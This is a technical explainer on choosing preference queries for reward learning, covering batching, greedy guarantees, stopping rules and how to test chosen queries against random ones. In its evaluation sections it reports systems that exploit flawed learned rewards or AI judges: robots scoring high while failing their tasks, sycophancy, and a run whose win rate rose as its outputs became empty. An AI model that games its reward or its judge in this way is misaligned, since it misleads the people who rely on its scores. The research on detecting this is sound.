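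A designer who is unsure of the setting can average the decision value over the likely ones. Suppose one question is worth 0.3 in the current kitchen and nothing elsewhere, while another is worth 0.1 in every kitchen. If the robot will do 20% of its work in the current kitchen, the first question is worth 0.06 on average, so the second is better. Lindner and colleagues propose a similar approach as future work, and Ellis and colleagues' metrics could already use trajectories from several settings.

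Poor candidate policies are a less visible problem. Both routes in the food example collect the cherry, so its rating cancels out. Suppose the person is allergic to cherries. A route that avoids the cherry becomes a candidate only if one of the sampled reward functions gives the cherry a very low rating. If none does, the robot never asks about the cherry and serves it. This could easily happen with only three candidate policies, as in the larger MuJoCo tests. Drawing more samples and updating the policies more often would help. A designer could also add a policy that avoids whatever the others have in common, or set aside a few questions for things every candidate policy does.

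If the designer can't say anything about where the system will work, they can't score queries by the decisions they inform. It is then reasonable to score queries by information gain about the whole reward function, since the only goal left is to learn as much as possible about what the person wants.

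## Asking in batches and deciding when to stop

A system that asks one question at a time makes the person wait while it searches for the next one. In a user study from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each question for a robot arm took about 45 seconds to generate, and several of the 15 participants complained about the delay. Asking one at a time also prevents several people from answering in parallel, and may require retraining a neural network after every answer. Many systems therefore choose a *batch* of questions, collect all the answers and then update once.

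On five simulated tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing queries one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per query, while choosing ten at a time took 4 to 6. Biyik and colleagues later found that batching cut the time from 36–146 seconds to about 3. Batching accounts for only part of the saving, because the one-at-a-time method constructed every query from scratch while the batch methods picked from 500,000 ready-made pairs.

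### What a batch loses

The highest-scoring queries tend to resemble each other. Suppose the mug robot has two nearly identical questions about which side of the laptop the person prefers, each with an information gain of 0.94 bits, while the question about paths A and B has a gain of only 0.30 bits. If the robot asks the two highest-scoring questions, it asks about the laptop twice. The second answer adds less than 0.05 bits, so the batch provides just under 1 bit in total, compared with 1.24 bits from one laptop question and the question about paths A and B.

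Batching increases the number of answers wasted on extreme questions. When the system asks one question at a time, a useless extreme question usually wastes only one answer, because its score then falls. In a batch, the score falls only after all ten questions have been chosen, so near-copies of the same extreme question can take all ten places.

A second disadvantage of batches, even varied ones, is that an answer can't guide later questions in the same batch. Suppose the smallest clearance the person will accept is equally likely to be any of eight distances, and each answer reliably says whether it is above or below some value. Three questions asked in turn can find it, because each can halve the remaining possibilities. Three questions fixed in advance can only narrow it down to two distances, and finding the exact distance in one batch takes seven questions.

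### Spreading the questions out

Finding the best possible batch is out of the question. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten queries from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh instead filter first and then spread the queries out:

1. Score every pair in the pool separately.
2. Keep the 200 with the highest scores.
3. Choose ten of those that differ from each other, judging by the feature differences between their two trajectories.
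4. Collect all ten answers, update the belief and start again.

The third step, which picks ten of the 200 queries, has several versions. *Medoids* sorts the queries into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each. *Boundary medoids* does the same after discarding every query that isn't on the outer edge of the 200. *Successive elimination* repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the one with the lower score, until ten are left. The baseline takes the ten queries with the highest scores.

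A *determinantal point process* (DPP) combines score and variety in a single formula. It gives each possible batch a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix. For two queries with scores q₁ and q₂, the simplest version is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

where s is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated queries to 1 for identical ones. If the two laptop questions have a similarity of 0.99, their determinant is 0.016. If the similarity between a laptop question and the one about A and B is 0.1, that pair gets 0.079, so the process favours it by five to one. One can picture each query as an arrow whose length is its score, with similar queries pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume that the arrows span, so it is large only when they are long and point different ways. (D-optimal design uses a determinant for much the same purpose.)

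In practice, the system looks for the most probable batch rather than drawing one at random. It starts with the highest-scoring query, then repeatedly adds the query that increases the determinant most.

The similarity measure can treat the same question as a very different one when A and B are swapped. It depends on the distance between the queries' feature differences, and swapping A and B reverses the sign of every difference. A designer could mostly avoid this with a fixed ordering rule, such as always listing the trajectory with more clearance first.

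Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, compared a DPP with the four earlier methods on four simulated tasks, using volume removal as the score. After 30 queries, the DPP learned the reward weights significantly better than all of them, except for a tie with successive elimination on one task. The designer also has to choose how much weight to give the scores relative to variety. For the driving task, tuning gave the scores no weight beyond the initial filter, although the setting made little difference on any task.

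Biyik and colleagues repeated the comparison with information gain as the score. They simulated 100 reward functions for each of five tasks, with 60 queries each, or 90 for the spacecraft landing task. The DPP did significantly better than every other method on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the landing task. Taking the top-scoring queries was the worst method overall. Random querying learned more slowly than the DPP during the first four minutes, even though it needs no optimisation.

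Boundary medoids beat ordinary medoids on every task, so restricting the choice to the edge of the shortlist helped. This is some evidence against the worry about extreme cases, but the conditions favoured extremes because the true rewards were linear and the simulated people never made mistakes.

There is less evidence from people. Ten people each answered 150 queries per task, chosen by successive elimination with volume removal. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing an object into the preferred basket. Nobody answered queries chosen by another method, so the study can't show that spreading the queries out helped.

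### Does choosing greedily come with a guarantee?

A system usually chooses questions *greedily*, whether it builds a batch or asks one at a time. It takes the question that looks best now without planning the rest. This works well when returns diminish. A score for lists of questions is *submodular* if adding a question to a list never raises the score more than adding it to a shorter list contained in it. For such a score, a greedily chosen list achieves at least 63% of the score of the best list of the same length, and a greedy list three times as long achieves at least 95% of that same best score.

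Sources disagree about whether information gain has this guarantee. Bıyık and colleagues state in *Asking Easy Questions* that it does. Ellis and colleagues say that no guarantee is known, citing *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a later paper by a team that overlaps with Bıyık's. That paper explains that information gain is submodular but not *adaptive submodular*. According to *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010), adaptive submodularity requires that a question's expected benefit never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are.

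An invented example shows how the two properties differ. Three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and answers are always correct. Question 1 distinguishes the first candidate from the other two, and Question 2 distinguishes the third from the first two.

- Before any answers, question 2 has an information gain of 0.29 bits.
- If question 1 rules out the first candidate, which happens 10% of the time, question 2 is worth a full bit.
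- If question 1 confirms the first candidate, question 2 is worth nothing.

On average, asking question 1 first reduces the value of question 2 from 0.29 to 0.10 bits, so returns diminish. But if question 1 gets the surprising answer, the value of question 2 more than triples. The proof in *Asking Easy Questions* uses a theorem about lists, which covers only the average.

So the guarantee holds if the system fixes all its questions before seeing any answers, but not if it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. It also requires answers to be independent once the reward function is known, a condition that *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) identifies. The usual response model assumes this, though people who get tired or try to be consistent with their earlier answers would violate it. The guarantee suits choosing queries within a batch better than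 the one-at-a-time loop it was written for. Even within a batch, the system must score each new query jointly with those already chosen, rather than take the queries with the highest individual scores.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, note that greedy information gain can do far worse than the best strategy in contrived cases, but they use it because it works well in practice. Volume removal does have a performance guarantee when each question is chosen using earlier answers. Bıyık and Sadigh extend this guarantee to batches by assuming that only the best question in each batch removes any volume. Under this pessimistic assumption, batches of ten could need up to 30 times as many questions as the best strategy to remove 95% as much volume. The guarantee also covers only the volume removed, not how well the system learns the reward function.

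Some other scores have more useful guarantees. Generalised binary search tries to split the remaining probability evenly with each question. When answers are always correct, it needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. For a million equally likely candidates, that factor is about 15. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* proves guarantees for noisy answers too, using a score other than information gain.

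### The stopping rule

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost, c(Q), and have the system pick the query with the highest value of

information gain(Q) − c(Q)

The system stops asking when even the best query has a negative value. The penalty for asking a question can depend on how long it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the trajectories are to compare.

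This rule isn't strictly optimal when later questions can depend on earlier answers. The paper argues that it is optimal because, if no single question is worth its cost now and returns diminish, no series of questions can be worth its total cost. But this argument also treats the questions as fixed in advance. In the example with three candidates, suppose each question costs 0.5 bits. Question 1 gains only 0.47 bits, so the rule stops immediately. Asking question 1, and then question 2 only after the surprising answer, would gain an average of 0.57 bits at an average cost of 0.55, so stopping immediately loses about 0.02 bits.

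Choosing the cost is a harder practical problem, because there is no natural way to convert between bits and a person's time. The researchers set it based on when learning levelled off for 100 simulated people, then tested it on 100 others. On all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point that maximized total information minus total cost. How well it would work with a cost based on real people's patience is unknown.

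### Stopping too late and too early

The rule can go wrong in both directions when the goal is a good decision. Suppose the mug robot can ask either of two questions and the answers are always correct. The first is which side of a laptop the person prefers, although the robot will never work near one. The second is whether the mug may pass over the person's keyboard. That route is worth 1 unit more than going round in 99% of cases, but 50 units less in the other 1%. Each question costs 0.1, in bits for one rule and in units of reward for the other. (All the numbers are invented.)

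| Question | Information gain (bits) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| Which side of the laptop? | 1 | 0 |
| May the mug pass over the keyboard? | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Under the information rule, the robot wastes a question on the laptop and then stops asking because 0.08 is less than 0.1. It carries the mug over the keyboard with a 1% chance of a serious mistake that one more question would have prevented. If the robot used a rule based on decision value, it would ask about the keyboard and then stop.

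A system that uses decision value to decide when to stop can also stop too early if it considers only one question at a time. Krause and Guestrin (2014) warn in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that choosing observations greedily has no performance guarantee in general. In the previous section's example of a shortcut with two unknown features, neither question had any decision value alone, but the two together were worth 0.25. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot should ask about one feature, then ask about the other only if the person likes the first. The average penalty is 0.15, which leaves a net gain of 0.10. A rule that considers one question at a time misses this gain because it never asks the first question.

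A designer could have the system look two or three questions ahead before it stops. The designer could also measure only information about which behaviour is best, as IDRL does in a slightly different form. By this measure, the first question about the shortcut provides 0.31 bits and the laptop question provides none. The keyboard question still provides only 0.08 bits, because information measures how likely a mistake is, not how serious it would be. Rare, serious mistakes therefore need a check that accounts for their severity.

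The system can run this check once per batch, which makes a slow calculation more practical. But it can stop only between batches, so with ten questions per batch it may ask up to nine more than it needs. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, because the first questions are the most informative. If the person's patience is the main constraint, it may help to make the batches smaller again towards the end.

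## Checking whether the chosen queries helped

After the last query, the designer has a learned reward function but no evidence yet that choosing the queries carefully was worth the effort. To find out, the designer has to run the same system with random queries and compare the results. Random queries did better than ensemble disagreement on some tasks as early as 2017, and they still beat some newer methods.

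### A procedure

1. Before asking anything, set aside test pairs, picked at random from the choices that the system will face.
2. Train one reward function on chosen queries and another on the same number of random queries. Use the same pool, the same starting answers and the same training method for both.
3. Record how extreme each query is.
4. Measure accuracy on the test pairs, separately for narrow and wide reward gaps.
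5. Let the system act on each reward function, and measure regret.
6. Repeat all of this several times, because a single run can mislead in either direction.

The comparison needs a second set of answers, which is a problem when answers are hard to collect. It takes less work to have people answer a few hundred random queries once, then let each method pick which of those answers to learn from. Shin and colleagues ran their pilot this way. The designer can also start with a simulated person, although a simulation won't show where real people's answers differ from the response model.

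If one method of choosing queries is much slower than another, comparing them after the same number of answers may not be right. A few extra minutes of computing hardly matter when a surgeon gives the answers. But if an AI model answers for almost nothing, random choice could collect many more answers in that time, so it is fairer to compare the methods using the same time and money.

For the third step, it's enough to log three numbers per query: the average predicted reward gap, the spread of the candidates' predicted answers, and how far the features lie from those of the system's ordinary behaviour. The random queries show which values are normal for the pool. Extreme queries can be useful. The question about 50 centimetres of clearance was more extreme than the ten-centimetre decision, but taught the robot more about that decision. Extreme queries are a concern when accuracy on narrow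 gaps is also poor.

### Accuracy by size of gap

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reward function learned from chosen queries is right on 97% of wide-gap pairs, where the gap is always 5 units of reward, and 58% of narrow-gap pairs. Another, learned from the same number of random queries, is right on 85% of wide-gap pairs and 70% of narrow-gap pairs. In the test set, 80% of the pairs have wide gaps, but 90% of the decisions that the system will face have narrow ones.

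| | Chosen queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Right on wide-gap pairs | 97% | 85% |
| Right on narrow-gap pairs | 58% | 70% |
| Right on the test set | 89% | 82% |
| Right on actual decisions | 62% | 72% |
| Regret per 100 decisions, if narrow gaps are 0.2 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Regret per 100 decisions, if narrow gaps are 1 | 39.3 | 34.5 |

The reward function scores 89% on the test set but will get only 62% of its decisions right, because the test set has the wrong mix of pairs. If the designer reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair, anyone can work out the accuracy for a different mix.

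Counting correct decisions isn't enough either. The random queries lead to more correct decisions, but if the narrow gaps are 0.2, the chosen queries lead to less regret because they prevent a few large mistakes. Once the narrow gaps exceed about 0.56, the random queries lead to less regret.

When real people answer the test queries, the true reward gap between the trajectories in each pair is unknown. Sorting the pairs by the learned reward function's gaps puts a close pair among the wide ones whenever the function wrongly predicts a large gap for it. It is safer to ask about each pair several times and sort by how evenly the answers split.

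Repeating the test questions also reduces the effect of noisy answers. With β = 1 and a reward gap of a third, a person picks the better trajectory only 58% of the time. A perfect reward function would agree with 58% of single answers, so the 58% in the table could be a failure or the best possible score, depending on how the designer measured it. At a gap of 0.5, one answer is right 62% of the time and the majority of nine independent answers is right 78% of the time. With only 100 narrow-gap test pairs, an accuracy of 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

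Accuracy counts a correct prediction the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* therefore also checks *calibration*, whether answers with a predicted probability of 80% occur about 80% of the time. A system that is right only 58% of the time when two trajectories have similar rewards can still use its predictions to decide when to ask for help, provided it predicts about 58% in those cases.

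### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

A reward function can pass every test described so far and still produce terrible behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on more than 52,000 comparisons each, with simulated answers. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and on the true ones, with three runs of each.

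| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward function favoured moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth. Until the spoon reaches the mouth, moving it further in that direction also brings it closer, so test pairs from the same kind of trajectories rarely exposed the difference. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

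Tien and colleagues also checked whether the fault lay in the reward function or in the robot's training by scoring both robots' behaviour with the learned reward function. In the reaching task, the bad behaviour, folding the arm and spinning, scored 45, and the good behaviour scored 3.4. The training had therefore found behaviour that scored highly, and the fault lay in the reward function. If the good behaviour had scored higher, the training would have been at fault. Any designer with one known good trajectory can run this check.

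Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a formula that shows why low error isn't enough. For a language model trained on a learned reward, they prove that

regret ≤ ½ × b × coverage × error

Here b measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward, and the error is the variance of the difference between the learned and true rewards on the tested responses. The regret also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Coverage is the largest factor by which any response is more common after training than in the test, whether the model is trained on the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. If coverage is enormous, the regret can still be large even when the error is small.

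Their simplest example has one good response and many bad ones that the original model rarely writes. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad (the numbers here are added for illustration). The true reward is 0 for the good response and −1 for a bad one, but the learned reward function gives bad responses +1. On responses from the original model, its mean squared error is 0.004, and it misranks about 0.2% of random pairs. Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(b × learned reward), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With b = 10, the share of bad responses rises from 0.1% to 96%.

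More test pairs from the original model would hardly help, because almost none would contain a bad response. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead collect labels on responses that training could make common, including ones the original model rarely produces. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting an AI judge with these labels reduced exploitation of its errors, while correcting it with labels on ordinary responses did not. The method assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the true reward, which a designer usually can't verify. A rougher version doesn't need this assumption. The designer can train the system on the learned reward, ask people to compare pairs of trajectories that it now produces, and check whether their answers agree with the reward function.

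Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee good training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the responses, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* If a reward function ranks everything correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses a language model is likely to write, the model has little to learn from and improves very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that a less accurate reward function can then train the model better, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters are consistent with the proof. The same reward function can also work well for one language model and not another, because different models write different responses.

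Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models scored well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several responses, but were worse for reinforcement learning. These reward models either came from a different base model than the model being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how closely benchmark rankings of reward models match their rankings in use, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Its own benchmark scored 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while two other benchmarks scored between 0.03 and 0.14.

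So the designer has to look at what the system does. With a simulated person, regret is easy to calculate. The designer can also show real people behaviour from the chosen-query and random-query systems, without saying which is which. If they prefer the chosen-query system's behaviour 73% of the time and β is 1, that behaviour is better by about 1 unit of reward. This comparison shows whether choosing the queries helped, but not how far either system falls short of the best possible behaviour.

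### A test that random choice mostly won

Oh and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on language models. They used DPO to train four models with up to 7 billion parameters, drawing on 10,000 examples from an existing dataset for each task. Every run lasted 625 steps, and only the choice of pairs differed. The active method kept the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable (highest entropy), then picked the response pairs with the widest implied reward margin.

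The implied reward of a response depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. A wide margin between the implied rewards of two responses therefore means training has already pushed the model strongly towards one over the other.

An AI judge then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses. Oh and colleagues tabulate 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs for each method. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with judges from the GPT-5 family. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random choice.

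The table shows some of the combinations. The accuracy columns give the average change, in percentage points, on seven general benchmarks. DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver are reward models used as judges, and DeBERTa is the weakest.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
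| Instruction following, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instruction following, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53% | 56% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Instruction following, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The active method's clearest advantage was avoiding the collapses in Gemma-2B's general ability on harmlessness, but the evidence for this is weak. With Beaver as judge, the random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points. One collapse of about 28 points and two unharmed runs would produce almost exactly that figure, so a single run may account for the difference. On instruction following, the results depended on the judge. With Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B lost 10.4 points with random choice and only 0.7 with the active method, while Gemma-2B lost more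 than 9 points with either. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy only with the active method, and Gemma-2B gained slightly with both.

A designer who tracks only the win rate can also mistake a failed run for a success. In one Gemma-2B run, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Meanwhile, the run's win rate, as measured by Beaver, rose above 70%.

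The study is good evidence against this rule but much weaker evidence against choosing queries in general, because Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, as they acknowledge. Their entropy measures uncertainty about what the model will write, not about what the judge wants. The final step favours wide gaps, and a similar widest-gap rule was among the rules that did worse than D-optimal design in Shen and colleagues' tests. Neither step calculates how much an answer would reveal about the reward.

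### Studies that found gains

Other recent studies of language models did find an advantage over random choice. The table sets their designs beside the one above.

| Study | Source of responses | Pairs chosen | Measure | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | Widest implied margin | Win rate of trained model (GPT-5 judge) | 55% | 49% |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | Large predicted or plausible gap | Gain of trained model on four benchmarks | +0.046 | +0.127 |
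| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | Large predicted or plausible gap | Gain of reward model on RewardBench 2 | +0.278 | +0.339 |
| Cercola and colleagues | The model in training | Likely best response and a strong or uncertain rival | Accuracy of reward model | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| Zhao and Jun | An existing dataset | Direction of preference still unclear | Accuracy of reward model, and its choice among eight responses | Lower | Higher |

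(The active figures for Melikidze and colleagues come from their better new method on each measure.)

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also found gains when there were few answers. Their best method is based on the Swiss-system chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records, and uses an approximation of information gain to choose the pairings.

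The largest gain in the table for the language models that Melikidze and colleagues trained was 0.137. It came from a baseline that asked no questions, so it is not good evidence that the questions were informative. The baseline always paired a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model, and assumed that the larger model's response was better. Reward models trained on those pairs gained only 0.100, far less than with random pairs. This supports the earlier suggestion that a pair can be useful as an example of what to write, even if it provides little information about what the judge wants.

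The reward model results are a fairer test of the questions. The advantage over random choice in these results was 0.061, about three times the difference the researchers treat as significant. InfoMax, an existing method that asks about the most uncertain pairs, did about as well as random choice for reward models and worse for language models.

### Why the results may differ

The variety of responses is probably the main reason why Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues got different results. Both favoured wide gaps and trained with DPO. But 30 models of very different quality will produce some excellent responses and some terrible ones, whereas one model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, which leaves a selection rule with fewer useful contrasts to choose from. This is close to Oh and colleagues' own explanation, that almost any pair from the current model is relevant.

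That can't be the full explanation, because Cercola and colleagues also took their responses from the model in training and still found a gain. However, they measured only the accuracy of the reward model, while Oh and colleagues measured what the trained language model wrote. The two measures are only weakly related, so a few points of accuracy might not have produced a better language model. Zhao and Jun leave the same question open, although they went one step further and used the learned reward function to choose between responses.

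How much of the model learns from the answers could also matter. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear reward function on a fixed language model, so the margins of error their method relies on are fairly reliable. In DPO the language model changes with every batch, so a pair that looked useful before an update may not be useful afterwards. Zhao and Jun's comparison also had 50 runs, which can reveal small gains that three runs would miss.

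Oh and colleagues also suggest that modern language models have learned so much before this stage that they need little steering. Model size alone doesn't explain why the results differ, since Melikidze and colleagues found their gains with an 8-billion-parameter model, slightly larger than any Oh and colleagues used.

None of these studies varied one factor at a time. A good first test would apply the same selection rule to a pool of responses from one model and a pool from 30. Until someone runs such a test, a designer whose responses all come from one model should start with random pairs, and switch only if a small trial shows that chosen pairs improve the trained model's behavior.

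### Comparing scores on one task

For robots and other control tasks, much of the software for such a trial already exists. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) describes a Python library that implements volume removal, information gain, maximum regret, Thompson sampling and a form of disagreement. A designer can run all of these methods with the same task, set of trajectories and simulated person, then use the library's assessment tools to compare the reward functions they learn. The library also includes the batch methods from the previous section, such as medoids and determinantal point processes.

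APReL's "disagreement" method looks for two sets of weights that are both likely but disagree, then shows the best trajectory under each. This is different from reward variance, which designers can add to the library if they want to test it. The version in the paper assumes a linear reward function and picks queries from a fixed set of trajectories. A designer can use it to find which score works best under those conditions, but not whether the person's preferences peak somewhere in the middle.

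### From symptoms to remedies

The table lists problems these checks can reveal. Several symptoms have more than one possible cause, so it makes sense to try a remedy on a small batch first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen queries do no better than random ones, and the log looks similar for both | The pool has too little variety | Ask at random, or add trajectories from other sources |
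| Accuracy is high on wide gaps but near 50% on narrow ones, and the queries were unusually extreme | Extreme questions used up the budget | Replace reward variance with information gain or decision value, and reserve some questions for pairs from real decisions |
| Accuracy is near 50% on narrow gaps, and the queries were mostly near-ties | Many answers were guesses | Ask about the same trade-off with larger differences, or repeat questions |
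| Accuracy on narrow gaps is low against single answers but high against majorities | The test answers are noisy | Keep the reward function and use repeated answers in the test |
| Accuracy is high, but the system behaves badly and the learned reward function prefers that behaviour to a known good trajectory | The reward function overrates something missing from the test pairs | Ask about the trained system's own trajectories, then retrain |
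| Accuracy is high and the system behaves badly, but the learned reward function prefers the known good trajectory | Training failed to find good behaviour | Improve the training, and check whether the likely trajectories all get nearly the same reward |
| The win rate rises while general ability falls | The system is exploiting the judge's errors | Read the responses, stop training earlier or use a better judge |
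| One run in three collapses | Training is unstable, or the run was unlucky | Do more runs before crediting or blaming the choice of queries |
| The person keeps giving an answer that every candidate considers unlikely | No candidate is close to the true reward | Add the missing feature, or use more flexible candidates |
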